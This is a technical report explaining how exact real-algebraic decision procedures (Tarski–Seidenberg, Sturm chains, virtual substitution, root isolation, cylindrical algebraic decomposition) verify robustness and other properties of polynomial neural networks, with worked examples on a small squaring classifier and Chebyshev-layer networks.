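# Exact real-algebraic decision procedures for polynomial networks

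## Polynomial networks and questions about them as sentences over the real numbers

A polynomial network is a neural network whose outputs are polynomials in its inputs, meaning sums of terms such as 3x₁²x₂. Most networks in use are not polynomial, because their layers apply functions such as the ReLU (which replaces negative numbers by zero) or the sigmoid (an S-shaped curve that involves the exponential). Verifying a network means proving that some property holds for every input in a region, whereas testing can only try finitely many inputs. For a polynomial network, such a property is a statement about polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers. The logician Alfred Tarski proved in 1930 that an algorithm can settle any statement of this kind. Such algorithms, called real-algebraic decision procedures, give exact answers, but their running time grows steeply with the number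 of variables. An image classifier may have hundreds or thousands of inputs, so much of the subject concerns which networks and which questions avoid the worst of that growth.

### How layers build polynomials

A feedforward network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases) and, except at the last layer, applies an activation function to every coordinate. Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks*, use an activation function that replaces each coordinate t with t^d, for a fixed whole number d.

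If every coordinate entering a layer is a polynomial of degree at most D, a weighted sum of these coordinates also has degree at most D, and the d-th power of that sum has degree at most d·D. The inputs have degree 1, so after s hidden layers the degree is at most d^s. The last layer has no activation and doesn't raise it. Generic weights, meaning all weights outside a thin exceptional set, attain the bound. If the layers use different powers, the total degree is their product, as Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025) note in *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*. Without biases the output is also homogeneous (all its terms have the same degree), which is the setting of *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks* (2026). The degree grows exponentially with depth, from 8 for three squaring layers to 1,024 for ten.

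Networks can also be polynomial without power activations. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) studies layers of the form g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx), where W and V are weight matrices and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Each output is a product of two linear expressions in x, and so a quadratic form xᵀQx. We can take Q to be symmetric, because its antisymmetric part contributes zero to xᵀQx. Appending a constant 1 to the input allows for biases, and setting W = V gives the squaring activation. Pearce and colleagues report that bilinear layers beat ordinary ReLU layers in language modelling and fall only slightly short of SwiGLU, a gated unit common in current models. A transformer with bilinear layers is still not a polynomial network, because its attention step uses a softmax, which contains exponentials.

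*Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* (Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues, 2022) studies image classifiers with no activation functions. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's vector, coordinate by coordinate, by a new linear function of the original input, then adds the previous vector. The degree rises by one per layer, whereas a power activation with exponent d would multiply it by d. The design saves storage because the number of weights grows only linearly with the degree, while the number of coefficients in a general polynomial grows exponentially.

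Attention without the softmax is polynomial. Let X be the matrix whose t columns are the input tokens, each a vector of d numbers. Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026), in *Algebraic Invariants of Lightning Self-Attention*, write the resulting module as V X (Xᵀ A X), where V and A are weight matrices. Every output entry is a cubic polynomial in the dt entries of X. Few of the possible cubic terms occur, because each term takes two of its factors from the same token and the third from the token whose output the module is computing. Their formula gives d(d+1)(3dt − 2d + 2)/6 distinct monomials (products of variables, without coefficients) for one output entry. For 16 tokens of dimension 4, this is 620 of the 45,760 cubic monomials in 64 variables. A classifier that applies a linear layer to all the outputs can use up to 9,920 and remains cubic.

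### A classifier with two inputs

The robustness paper of Alexandr and colleagues contains a network small enough to follow by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden units with the squaring activation and two output scores, one for each class. Before squaring, the hidden units hold

z₁ = x₁ + 2x₂ and z₂ = 3x₁ + x₂ + 1.

The score of the first class is 2z₁² + z₂² + 2, and the score of the second is z₁² + 2z₂² + 1. Expanding the squares gives

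11x₁² + 14x₁x₂ + 9x₂² + 6x₁ + 2x₂ + 3 for the first class,

19x₁² + 16x₁x₂ + 6x₂² + 12x₁ + 4x₂ + 3 for the second.

The network predicts the class with the larger score, so only the difference matters. The score of the predicted class minus the score of a rival, written as one polynomial in the inputs, is the margin polynomial. With the first class as the predicted one, it is

B = −8x₁² − 2x₁x₂ + 3x₂² − 6x₁ − 2x₂.

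The inputs where B is zero form the decision boundary, which here is a hyperbola. An input's robustness radius is its distance to the nearest point on that boundary.

At the input (0, 1), which the paper does not single out, both hidden units hold 2, the scores are 14 and 13, and B equals 1. Does B stay positive at every input within distance 1/10? The gradient of B at (0, 1) is (−8, 4), with length √80, about 8.94. If B were linear, it would first reach zero at distance 1/8.94, or about 0.112, just outside the disc of radius 1/10. But B falls faster than this linear estimate. At (1/10, 19/20), where the estimate is zero, B is −1/16 and the second class wins. The robustness radius is therefore smaller than 0.112, and deciding whether it is larger than 0.1 needs an argument that covers every point of the disc.

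### Properties as sentences

Write ∀ for "for all", ∃ for "there exists", ∧ for "and", and → for "implies". The robustness question for the small classifier is whether this sentence is true:

∀x₁ ∀x₂ [ x₁² + (x₂ − 1)² ≤ 1/100 → −8x₁² − 2x₁x₂ + 3x₂² − 6x₁ − 2x₂ > 0 ].

The sentence uses the squared distance to avoid a square root. With more than two classes, it has one such conclusion for each rival class, joined by "and".

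Verification programs usually look for a counterexample instead. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, define a verification query as the question whether some input x and output y exist such that the network maps x to y and the pair has a stated property. One states the violation as the property:

∃x₁ ∃x₂ [ x₁² + (x₂ − 1)² ≤ 1/100 ∧ B ≤ 0 ].

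If a solver finds the formula satisfiable, the values it returns give an input that changes the prediction. If the solver proves the formula unsatisfiable, the classifier is robust in the disc.

The region can also be a box, which linear inequalities describe. Abad Rocamora and colleagues use one, letting each coordinate vary separately by at most ε. Using a box instead of a disc changes the answer for the small classifier. The square of points whose coordinates each differ from those of (0, 1) by at most 1/10 has a corner at (1/10, 9/10), where B is −0.23, so the classifier is not robust on that square. The corner is about 0.141 from the centre, outside the disc, so it is not a counterexample to robustness on the disc.

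A bound on an output over a region has the same form. The sentence

∀x₁ ∀x₂ [ 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 ∧ 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1 → 11x₁² + 14x₁x₂ + 9x₂² + 6x₁ + 2x₂ + 3 ≤ M ]

contains a letter M that no quantifier governs, so it is a condition on M and not yet true or false. All the coefficients are positive, the score is largest at (1, 1), and the whole formula is equivalent to M ≥ 45. To pass from a formula with quantifiers to an equivalent one without them, as from the formula above to M ≥ 45, is quantifier elimination.

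Equality of two networks f and g is the sentence ∀x f(x) = g(x), with one equation for each output. Networks with different parameters can be equal. For example, reversing the signs of the weights into z₁ doesn't change the network's outputs, because the activation squares z₁. Exact equality is easy to check once the polynomials are multiplied out, because two polynomials agree at all real inputs only if their coefficients agree. In practice, such as after compressing a network, the question is more often whether |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε throughout a region, which can also be expressed with polynomial inequalities.

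Each of these sentences uses only one kind of quantifier over the inputs. A run of consecutive quantifiers of the same kind is called a quantifier block, and some natural questions need two blocks. For example, "Does the unit square contain a point such that the entire disc of radius 1/10 around it belongs to the first class?" becomes a sentence that begins with ∃ for the centre of the disc and continues with ∀ for the points in the disc.

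### The Tarski–Seidenberg theorem and where it stops

A semialgebraic set is a set of real points defined by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities joined by "and", "or" and "not". Examples include discs, boxes and the set of inputs on which a polynomial network predicts a given class. Tarski, and later Abraham Seidenberg independently, proved that projecting a semialgebraic set from n + 1 dimensions to n by dropping a coordinate gives another semialgebraic set. The proof is constructive and yields the polynomials that describe the projection. Describing the projection can require inequalities even if the original set is defined by equations alone. For example, projecting the parabola a = x² onto the a-axis gives the half-line a ≥ 0.

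Dropping a coordinate corresponds to placing ∃ in front of a formula, since a point lies in the projection exactly when some value of the dropped coordinate extends it to a point of the original set. "For all" reduces to the same operation, because "for all x, P" means "there is no x for which P fails". An algorithm can therefore remove the quantifiers one at a time by counting the real roots of polynomials in a single variable. If the formula has no free variables, the result is a combination of comparisons between fixed numbers, such as −1/16 > 0, which a program can check. This makes the sentences above decidable, meaning that an algorithm always terminates and determines whether each one is true. The weights must be numbers that a computer can represent exactly, such as rational numbers.

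The weights can also be treated as variables, since the outputs are polynomials in them. The set of functions that a fixed architecture can express as its weights vary is then a projection, and *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks* uses the theorem to show that this set is semialgebraic. It is therefore also decidable whether some network with a given architecture computes a given polynomial.

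ReLU networks also fall under the theorem, since y = ReLU(b) means "b > 0 and y = b, or b ≤ 0 and y = 0". The exponential function does not, because a function whose graph is semialgebraic can grow no faster than some power of x, and the exponential grows faster than every power. The sigmoid eˣ/(1 + eˣ) is also excluded, because it approaches 1 faster than any such function could. Tarski asked whether the real numbers with the exponential added still have a decision algorithm, and the question remains open. Isac and colleagues showed that a verification algorithm for networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU activations exists if and only if Tarski's problem has a positive answer.

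The short direction of their proof replaces each y = sigmoid(t) with (eᵗ + 1)·y = eᵗ, which turns the query into a sentence with exponentials. The other direction recovers multiplication and the exponential from the activations using NLReLU, the function ln(ReLU(x) + 1), which few networks contain. The equivalence therefore leaves open whether networks with sigmoids alone are easier, and earlier work that Isac and colleagues cite shows that queries about sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer are decidable. The obstacle also applies only to exact answers. If one tolerates an error ε in the output, deciding whether an output can reach a given value becomes NP-complete, which is hard in the worst case but decidable. A softmax at the very end of a classifier adds no difficulty, since it preserves the order of the scores and one can compare them before applying it.

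### Sound and complete

A sound verifier never certifies a false property, and a complete verifier always terminates with a correct yes or no. Definitions vary in the literature. Isac and colleagues call an algorithm sound if all its answers, yes or no, are correct, and complete if it always terminates. Abad Rocamora and colleagues call an algorithm sound if every property it reports as verified is true, and complete if every property it reports as falsified is false.

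Interval arithmetic is sound but not complete. Bounding each term of B separately over the square of half-width 1/20 around (0, 1) and adding the worst cases gives −0.02 − 0.105 + 2.7075 − 0.3 − 2.1 = 0.1825. The sum is positive, so the classifier is robust on that square and on the disc inside it. At half-width 1/10 the same sum is −0.67, which doesn't settle whether the classifier is robust on the disc, because the worst cases of the separate terms occur at different points and no single input attains them all. A verifier that stops here must return "unknown". Splitting the square into smaller pieces and bounding each one sharpens the estimate, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues combine such splitting with tighter bounds to reach the exact minimum in the limit. Procedures based on the Tarski–Seidenberg theorem are sound and complete without taking a limit, but they may take too long to finish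 in practice.

### Two encodings and two rates of growth

A network can enter a sentence in two ways. One can multiply out all the layers and use the composed margin polynomial, as above, so that the only variables are the inputs. Or one can keep a variable for each hidden unit and state each layer as equations, in the manner of the worked query of Isac and colleagues. For the small classifier this gives

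∃x₁ ∃x₂ ∃z₁ ∃z₂ [ x₁² + (x₂ − 1)² ≤ 1/100 ∧ z₁ = x₁ + 2x₂ ∧ z₂ = 3x₁ + x₂ + 1 ∧ z₁² − z₂² + 1 ≤ 0 ].

With squaring activations, every polynomial in the layered form has degree at most 2, however deep the network is, but keeping the degree this low requires more variables. The counts below are for networks with squaring activations and no zero weights or biases. They include constant terms but not the description of the region.

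| Network | Composed: variables | Composed: degree | Composed: monomials | Layered: variables | Layered: degree | Layered: monomials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 inputs, one hidden layer of 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 11 |
| 4 inputs, three hidden layers of 4 | 4 | 8 | 495 | 16 | 2 | 77 |
| 10 inputs, three hidden layers of 10 | 10 | 8 | 43,758 | 40 | 2 | 371 |

The composed count is the number of monomials of degree at most D in n variables, which is the binomial coefficient "n + D choose D". In the layered form, each hidden unit contributes one equation with its own variable, one term for each unit of the previous layer, and a constant. In the last row, this gives twelve monomials for each of the thirty units, plus eleven for the margin.

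The layered form is much shorter, but decision procedures are far more sensitive to the number of variables than to the length of the formula. Their running time is singly exponential if it grows like cⁿ in the number n of variables, and doubly exponential if it grows like c to the power 2ⁿ. With c = 2, five variables give 32 in the singly exponential case and about 4.3 billion in the doubly exponential case. Ten variables give 1,024 and a number with 309 digits. The base c depends on the degree, so the composed form's degree of 8 raises its running time. A crude estimate is the degree raised to the number of variables. For the ten-input network, this is 8¹⁰, about a billion, in the composed form and 2⁴⁰, about a trillion, in the layered form. If the exponent is 2ⁿ instead of n, the estimate has 925 digits for the composed form and more than 300 billion digits for the layered form.

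## One input: counting real roots and removing a quantifier

With a single input, every question from the previous section concerns polynomials in one variable, and only the degree can make it hard. A network with one unit per layer shows that depth can multiply the real roots as well as the degree. Let each layer send z to 2z² − 1, which is the squaring activation followed by a weight of 2 and a bias of −1. Two layers give

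2(2x² − 1)² − 1 = 8x⁴ − 8x² + 1.

This is T₄, the Chebyshev polynomial of degree 4. The Chebyshev polynomial Tₙ of degree n is defined by Tₙ(cos θ) = cos(nθ). Since 2cos²θ − 1 = cos 2θ, each layer doubles the angle, and L layers compute the Chebyshev polynomial of degree 2^L. As θ runs from 0 to π, cos(2^L·θ) equals zero 2^L times. The output therefore has 2^L distinct roots between −1 and 1, the most its degree allows.

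Adding width does not double the number of roots as adding depth does. A single hidden layer of squaring units, however wide, computes a polynomial of degree 2 in x, which has at most two roots. *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (2016) accordingly gives a bound on oscillations with the number of layers in the exponent and the number of nodes in the base. Ten squaring units, one per layer, give 1,024 roots, and the report later uses this doubling in a lower bound on the complexity of quantifier elimination.

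The output grows very quickly outside [−1, 1], and the ten-layer network's output exceeds 10⁶² at x = 1.01. No polynomial of degree n that stays between −1 and 1 on that interval grows faster outside it than Tₙ, a property that *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) uses.

### Sturm's theorem

In 1829 Charles Sturm found a way to count the real roots of a polynomial p without computing them. The method builds a chain that starts with p and its derivative p′. Each later member is the negated remainder from dividing the member two places back by the previous one, and the chain ends when the remainder is zero. For a number a, let V(a) be the number of sign changes along the chain at a, ignoring zeros. If a < b and p is not zero at a or b, then p has V(a) − V(b) distinct real roots between them.

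For T₄ the chain is

p₀ = 8x⁴ − 8x² + 1, p₁ = 32x³ − 16x, p₂ = 4x² − 1, p₃ = 8x, p₄ = 1.

To get p₂, for example, subtract (x/4)·p₁ from p₀, which leaves −4x² + 1, and reverse the sign. The values at four points are:

| x | p₀ | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Sign changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −16 | 3 | −8 | 1 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1/2 | −1/2 | −4 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 16 | 3 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

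The count falls from 4 at −1 to 0 at 1, so T₄ has four roots between −1 and 1. The rows in between show that two are below 0, one is between 0 and 1/2, and one is between 1/2 and 1.

The theorem holds because the count can change only at a root of p. If a later member of the chain vanishes at some point, the division step ensures that its two neighbours have opposite signs there, as p₁ and p₃ do at x = 1/2. The three together therefore contribute one sign change both just before and just after the point. At a root of p, p and p′ have opposite signs just before and equal signs just after, so the count drops by one.

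Now add a bias of 11/10 to the output. The chain becomes

8x⁴ − 8x² + 21/10, 32x³ − 16x, 4x² − 21/10, −(4/5)x, 21/10.

The signs of the Sturm sequence are +, −, +, +, + at −1 and +, +, +, −, + at 1. Both lists have two sign changes, so T₄ + 11/10 has no root in the interval. It is positive at x = 1, so the output is positive on all of [−1, 1].

This polynomial also has a shorter proof of positivity, because it equals 2(2x² − 1)² + 1/10. Every polynomial in one variable that is never negative is a sum of squares, and *Positive Univariate Polynomials* (2025) computes such sums from approximate complex roots. Its implementation starts at a modest precision and doubles it whenever the inequalities it needs fail.

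Interval arithmetic would also succeed here if applied layer by layer. The map 2z² − 1 sends [−1, 1] onto itself, so the output stays at or above 1/10. This works because each layer uses its input only once. On the expanded polynomial, where x occurs twice, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −5.9. In wider networks several units share an input, so interval arithmetic loses precision even layer by layer.

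### An unknown bias

Replace 11/10 by a letter c. For which c does some input make the output zero or negative? As a formula, the question is

∃x [ 8x⁴ − 8x² + 1 + c ≤ 0 ].

The output is positive when x is large in either direction, so it reaches zero or below exactly when it has a real root. The chain now contains c:

8x⁴ − 8x² + 1 + c, 32x³ − 16x, 4x² − (1 + c), 8(1 − c)x, 1 + c.

For the whole real line, the signs far to the left and right replace the signs at the endpoints. They depend only on the leading coefficients, and only two of these, 8(1 − c) and 1 + c, involve c. This gives five cases. At c = 1 and c = −1, a remainder vanishes and the chain is shorter.

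| Value of c | Changes at −∞ | Changes at +∞ | Distinct real roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| c < −1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| c = −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| −1 < c < 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| c = 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| c > 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

A root exists in every row but the last, so the formula is equivalent to c ≤ 1. The same condition holds for every depth L ≥ 1, because each of these Chebyshev polynomials has minimum −1.

### Tarski's elimination procedure

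Tarski's procedure applies this calculation to any formula. When it eliminates x, the coefficients along the chain are polynomials in the remaining variables. The procedure splits into cases by whether each coefficient it encounters is negative, zero or positive. Within each case, the chain has a fixed shape and a fixed number of sign changes, so the number of roots is known. The output is a list of the cases in which the original formula is true, joined by "or".

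Most formulas contain several polynomials, so the procedure must also count the roots of p at which another polynomial q is positive. Tarski generalised Sturm's theorem for this purpose by starting the chain with p and p′·q. The number of sign changes at −∞ minus the number at +∞ then equals the number of roots with q > 0 minus the number with q < 0. With p = T₄ and q = 2x − 1, the chain has one sign change at −∞ and three at +∞, a difference of −2. Since T₄ has four real roots and none at 1/2, one root is larger than 1/2 and three are smaller. A formula with only strict inequalities has no equation p = 0 to start from. An interval on which it holds either extends to infinity or lies between two roots of the product of its polynomials. In the second case, the derivative of the product has a root between them, which can serve as the test point.

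Repeated elimination is slow because each step can make the formula exponentially longer, and the next step starts from that longer formula. A formula with s polynomials has up to 3^s combinations of signs, and the coefficients of the chains add further cases. If each step only turned a formula of size n into one of size 2^n, a formula of size 4 would grow to 16, then to 65,536, then to a number with 19,729 digits. Eliminating k variables in this way gives a tower of k exponentials. Because the tower's height rises with the number of variables, no tower of fixed height bounds the running time on all formulas. Cylindrical algebraic decomposition, the subject of the next section, reduced the running time to doubly exponential.

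Tarski nevertheless had computation in mind. According to UC Press, which published the revised edition of his monograph, the war stopped the monograph's planned publication in 1939. The RAND Corporation revived the project in 1948, and the resulting text emphasized the possibility of a machine that could make such decisions.

### Virtual substitution

Removing a quantifier takes much less computation if its variable has degree at most two, because the quadratic formula then gives every root explicitly. Volker Weispfenning treated the linear case in 1988, and he and his students later extended the method to higher bounded degrees, as *Identifying the Parametric Occurrence of Multiple Steady States for some Biological Networks* (2019) recounts. The method, called virtual substitution, eliminates ∃x by substituting a finite list of test points for x and joining the resulting formulas with "or".

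A finite list of test points is enough because the solutions of polynomial inequalities in one variable form finitely many intervals. If the inequalities are not strict, a nonempty solution set either extends to −∞ or has a leftmost point, which is a root of one of the polynomials. So we only need to try −∞ and the roots. With strict inequalities, the left endpoint of an interval may not be a solution, so *A Generalized Framework for Virtual Substitution* (2015) also tries points infinitesimally to the right of the roots.

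A test point may contain a fraction or a square root, which polynomial formulas don't allow. Virtual substitution therefore never writes the root down. It replaces the whole inequality by an equivalent one without the root, an idea that *Better Answers to Real Questions* (2015) describes as central to the approach. For r ≥ 0, for example, the condition a + b√r ≤ 0 is equivalent to

(a ≤ 0 ∧ a² − b²r ≥ 0) ∨ (b ≤ 0 ∧ a² − b²r ≤ 0).

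The Chebyshev network suits this method if its layers stay separate. With a variable z for the first layer, the question about c becomes

∃z ∃x [ z = 2x² − 1 ∧ 2z² − 1 + c ≤ 0 ].

The equation for x has a real solution exactly when z ≥ −1, so removing x leaves

∃z [ z ≥ −1 ∧ 2z² − 1 + c ≤ 0 ].

The test points for z are −1 and the two roots ±√((1 − c)/2), which exist only if c ≤ 1. The point −∞ fails because it violates z ≥ −1. Substituting −1 gives c ≤ −1. The negative root satisfies z ≥ −1 when −1 ≤ c ≤ 1, and the positive root satisfies it whenever c ≤ 1. At least one of these three conditions holds exactly when c ≤ 1, as before.

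In a deeper network, removing each layer's variable leaves the same condition, "at least −1", on the next layer. Twenty layers take twenty such steps, whereas the expanded polynomial has degree 1,048,576. In this network, the layered form therefore takes far less computation than the expanded one, although it has more variables.

The advantage depends on every variable staying quadratic, and the squares in the rule for a + b√r tend to raise the degree. In the two-input classifier of the previous section, x₁ is quadratic in both the disc constraint and the margin polynomial, so virtual substitution can remove it. Substituting the disc's roots for x₁ into the margin polynomial then leaves a polynomial of degree 4 in x₂, which the quadratic method cannot handle. A Sturm chain can handle it because only one variable is left, but this would not work with a third input. *Verified Quadratic Virtual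 Substitution for Real Arithmetic* (2021) presents a formally verified version of the quadratic method for the proof assistant Isabelle.

### Storing an irrational root exactly

If c = 1, the output is 2(2x² − 1)², which is zero at ±1/√2 and positive everywhere else. The only inputs that violate strict positivity are irrational, so no test on rational or floating-point inputs can find them. An exact procedure must be able to return such a number and calculate with it.

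A program can represent a real algebraic number exactly by storing a polynomial with rational coefficients and an interval with rational endpoints that contains exactly one of its roots. For example, the pair (2x² − 1, [0, 1]) represents 1/√2. Finding such intervals for all the real roots of a polynomial is called root isolation. The interval can be wide, because it only has to separate the root from the others, and the program can narrow it when it needs more digits. *Exact Decisions and Certified Values in $L_\infty$-Norm Computation from State-Space Representations* (2026) gives the example of √2, defined exactly by x² − 2 and the interval [1, 2], which can be narrowed to [1.41, 1.42].

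The simplest way to refine the interval is to halve it. The largest root of T₄, about 0.924, lies between 1/2 and 1. At the midpoint, T₄(3/4) = −31/32, and T₄(1) = 1 has the opposite sign, so the root lies between 3/4 and 1. Each step uses only rational arithmetic.

To find the sign of another polynomial q at a stored root α of p, a program first computes the greatest common divisor of p and q. If this divisor has a root in the isolating interval, that root is α, and q(α) is zero. Otherwise the program narrows the interval until q has no root in it and takes the sign of q at any point inside. Without the divisor check, the narrowing would never stop when q(α) is zero, because the interval would always contain a root of q.

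### What root isolation costs

A Sturm chain can isolate roots by itself, as the table for T₄ showed, but most software uses a faster test. By Descartes' rule of signs, the number of sign changes in a polynomial's coefficients exceeds its number of positive roots by an even number, possibly zero. To test an interval (a, b), the program substitutes (ax + b)/(x + 1) for the variable, which maps the positive numbers onto the interval, and multiplies by a power of x + 1 to clear the denominators. If the new coefficients have no sign changes, the interval contains no root, and if they have one sign change, it contains exactly one root. If they have more, the program splits the interval and repeats the test on each part.

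For T₄ on (0, 1) the new polynomial is x⁴ + 4x³ − 2x² − 12x + 1, which has two sign changes. Splitting at 1/2 gives x⁴ + 4x³ + 4x² − 1/2 on the left and −x⁴/2 − 4x³ − 8x² − 4x + 1 on the right. Each has one sign change, so each half contains one root. For T₄ + 11/10 the test on (0, 1) also finds two sign changes, although there are no roots, so the program has to keep splitting. Each test gives less information than a Sturm chain but takes much less computation.

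In the worst case, neither method looks practical. For a polynomial of degree d whose integer coefficients have τ bits, both take on the order of d⁴τ² bit operations, ignoring logarithmic factors. To explain why Descartes' method is nevertheless fast, Ergür, Tonelli-Cueto and Tsigaridas (2025) proved in *Beyond Worst-Case Analysis for Symbolic Computation* that, for random integer coefficients, it takes about d² + dτ expected bit operations on [−1, 1], compared with d²τ for Sturm's method. When d and τ are both 1,000, this is 2 million compared with a billion. They identify computing the chain as the bottleneck in Sturm's method, and report that Descartes solvers routinely handle degrees of several thousand.

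Kobel, Rouillier and Sagraloff (2016), in *Computing Real Roots of Real Polynomials ... and now For Real!*, measured running times on a server with a limit of ten minutes. They know of no competitive implementation of Sturm's method. Their own program, ANewDsc, combines Descartes' test with Newton's method, which closes in quickly on tightly clustered roots, and its worst-case cost is about d³ + d²τ. They compared it with a simplified version of RS, the default real root solver in Maple, and with the solvers in Mathematica and Sage. The comparison also included MPSolve, which finds complex roots. For random coefficients of 1,024 bits the times in seconds were:

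| Degree | MPSolve | Mathematica | Sage | RS | ANewDsc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 4,096 | 37.5 | 2.7 | 29.1 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| 8,192 | 159.4 | 22.1 | 183.5 | 36.0 | 36.5 |
| 16,384 | 578.9 | 376.6 | over 600 | 275.1 | 279.0 |

Random polynomials have few real roots, and these are well separated. Mignotte polynomials, a standard hard case, have two real roots extremely close together. On one of degree 1,025, with coefficients of only 14 bits, RS timed out, while ANewDsc took 0.7 seconds. This fits the conclusion of *On the Complexity of Real Root Isolation* (2010) that the difficulty depends only on where the roots lie.

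The degrees in the table would correspond to Chebyshev networks of 10 to 14 layers, but the polynomials of these networks are probably slower to solve than random ones of the same degree, because all of their roots are real and their expanded coefficients are large, more than 20,000 bits at 14 layers. The worst-case bound for ANewDsc grows by a factor of about eight with each added layer.

A solver needs high precision to find the roots of the expanded polynomial. The number of bits it needs grows with the logarithm of a root's sensitivity, which measures how far the root moves when the coefficients change slightly. By the formula in Imbach and Moroz (2023), *Fast evaluation and root finding for polynomials with floating-point coefficients*, the sensitivity of the largest root of the ten-layer network is about 2^1280.

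Evaluating the network layer by layer avoids these coefficients. *Root isolation for analytic functions using cubic hermite interpolation* (Raffalli, 2026) uses only values of a function and its derivative. On each interval, the algorithm fits a cubic to the values and slopes at the two ends and compares it with the function at a few points. If the cubic is close to the function, the algorithm accepts the cubic's sign changes as those of the function. Otherwise, it splits the interval. On Chebyshev polynomials, the running time grew in proportion to the degree, and the method was consistently faster than RS and PARI/GP, another computer algebra system. On some families of test polynomials, it missed roots until the threshold was made stricter. Raffalli proved that every interval returned contains at least one root, but not that the list is complete. Apart from rounding errors, the method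 can therefore refute the claim that a network's output is always positive, but an empty list of roots does not prove the claim.

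## Two inputs: cylindrical algebraic decomposition of a small classifier

With one input, the roots of the polynomials divide the line into finitely many pieces, and testing one point in each piece is enough to answer any question about signs. With two inputs, the zeros of a polynomial form a curve, and the regions between curves can have complicated shapes. In 1975 George Collins published an algorithm that divides the plane, or a space of any dimension, into finitely many cells on each of which every given polynomial keeps one sign (positive, negative or zero). In the plane, the cells are stacked in vertical cylinders over the cells of a line. Both the division and the algorithm are called cylindrical algebraic decomposition (CAD).

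The algorithm has three phases. Projection produces polynomials in x₁ alone whose roots mark where the arrangement of the curves above the x₁-axis can change. Root isolation finds these roots, which divide the axis into pieces. Lifting takes one sample point from each piece, divides the vertical line through it, and extends the result to the whole piece.

The two-input classifier from the first section is small enough to show all three. The question was whether its margin polynomial B stays positive on the disc of radius 1/10 around (0, 1). Let C be the polynomial that is zero on the circle and negative inside it. Sorted by powers of x₂, the two polynomials are

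B = 3x₂² − (2x₁ + 2)x₂ − (8x₁² + 6x₁),

C = x₂² − 2x₂ + x₁² + 0.99.

### Projection

The discriminant of a quadratic ax² + bx + c is b² − 4ac, which is zero exactly when the quadratic has a double root. The resultant of two polynomials is an expression in their coefficients that is zero when they have a common root, real or complex. For two quadratics with coefficients a₁, b₁, c₁ and a₂, b₂, c₂, it is

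(a₁c₂ − a₂c₁)² − (a₁b₂ − a₂b₁)(b₁c₂ − b₂c₁).

If we treat x₁ as part of the coefficients, B and C give three polynomials in x₁:

- the discriminant of B, 4(25x₁² + 20x₁ + 1),
- the discriminant of C, 4(1/100 − x₁²),
- the resultant of B and C, 125x₁⁴ + 160x₁³ + 57.3x₁² − 16.32x₁ + 0.9009.

These three projection polynomials are enough because, between their roots, the number and vertical order of the real roots of B and C above x₁ stay the same. As x₁ moves along the line, the roots of B and C on the vertical line above it move continuously. None can escape to infinity, because that happens only where a leading coefficient vanishes, and here the leading coefficients are the constants 3 and 1. A real root can therefore disappear only by meeting another root of the same polynomial and turning into a complex pair with it, and the discriminant is zero where they meet. New real roots appear by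 the same process in reverse. A root of B can pass a root of C only by coinciding with it, which makes the resultant zero.

### Dividing the line

The discriminant of B has the roots (−2 ± √3)/5, about −0.746 and −0.054. The discriminant of C has the roots −0.1 and 0.1.

The resultant has no real root. For negative x₁, the term −16.32x₁ is positive, and the three higher terms sum to x₁²(125x₁² + 160x₁ + 57.3). The quadratic in brackets has a negative discriminant, so it is always positive. For positive x₁, the resultant is convex, and its minimum, near x₁ = 0.098, is about 0.014. A program would show this with a Sturm chain. Since the resultant is never zero, the decision boundary and the circle do not meet.

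The four roots divide the line into nine cells: the four points themselves and the five intervals around them.

### Lifting

For each of the nine cells, the algorithm substitutes the sample value of x₁ into B and C and finds the real roots in x₂. If there are k distinct roots, they divide the vertical line into 2k + 1 cells, which are the roots themselves and the intervals between and beyond them.

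| Cell of the x₁ line | Sample x₁ | Roots of C | Roots of B | Cells above | Cells in the disc | B at the samples in the disc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below −0.746 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 | |
| −0.746 | (−2 − √3)/5 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | |
| −0.746 to −0.1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1.72 |
| −0.1 to −0.054 | −0.08 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 1.35, 1.59, 1.85 |
| −0.054 | (−2 + √3)/5 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 1.08, 1.41, 1.77 |
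| −0.054 to 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 3 | 0.63, 1, 1.43 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 0.12 |
| above 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 | |

The decomposition has 45 cells, and 11 of them make up the closed disc. B is positive at the sample point of each of these 11 cells. Its sign cannot change within a cell, so B is positive on the whole disc and the classifier is robust there. The interval arithmetic in the first section could not decide this.

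The value of B at a sample point gives the sign of B on the whole cell, but not its smallest value there. For example, the lower arc of the circle between x₁ = −0.054 and x₁ = 0.1 is one cell. B is 0.63 at its sample point, (0, 0.9), but only 0.054 at (0.096, 0.972) on the same arc.

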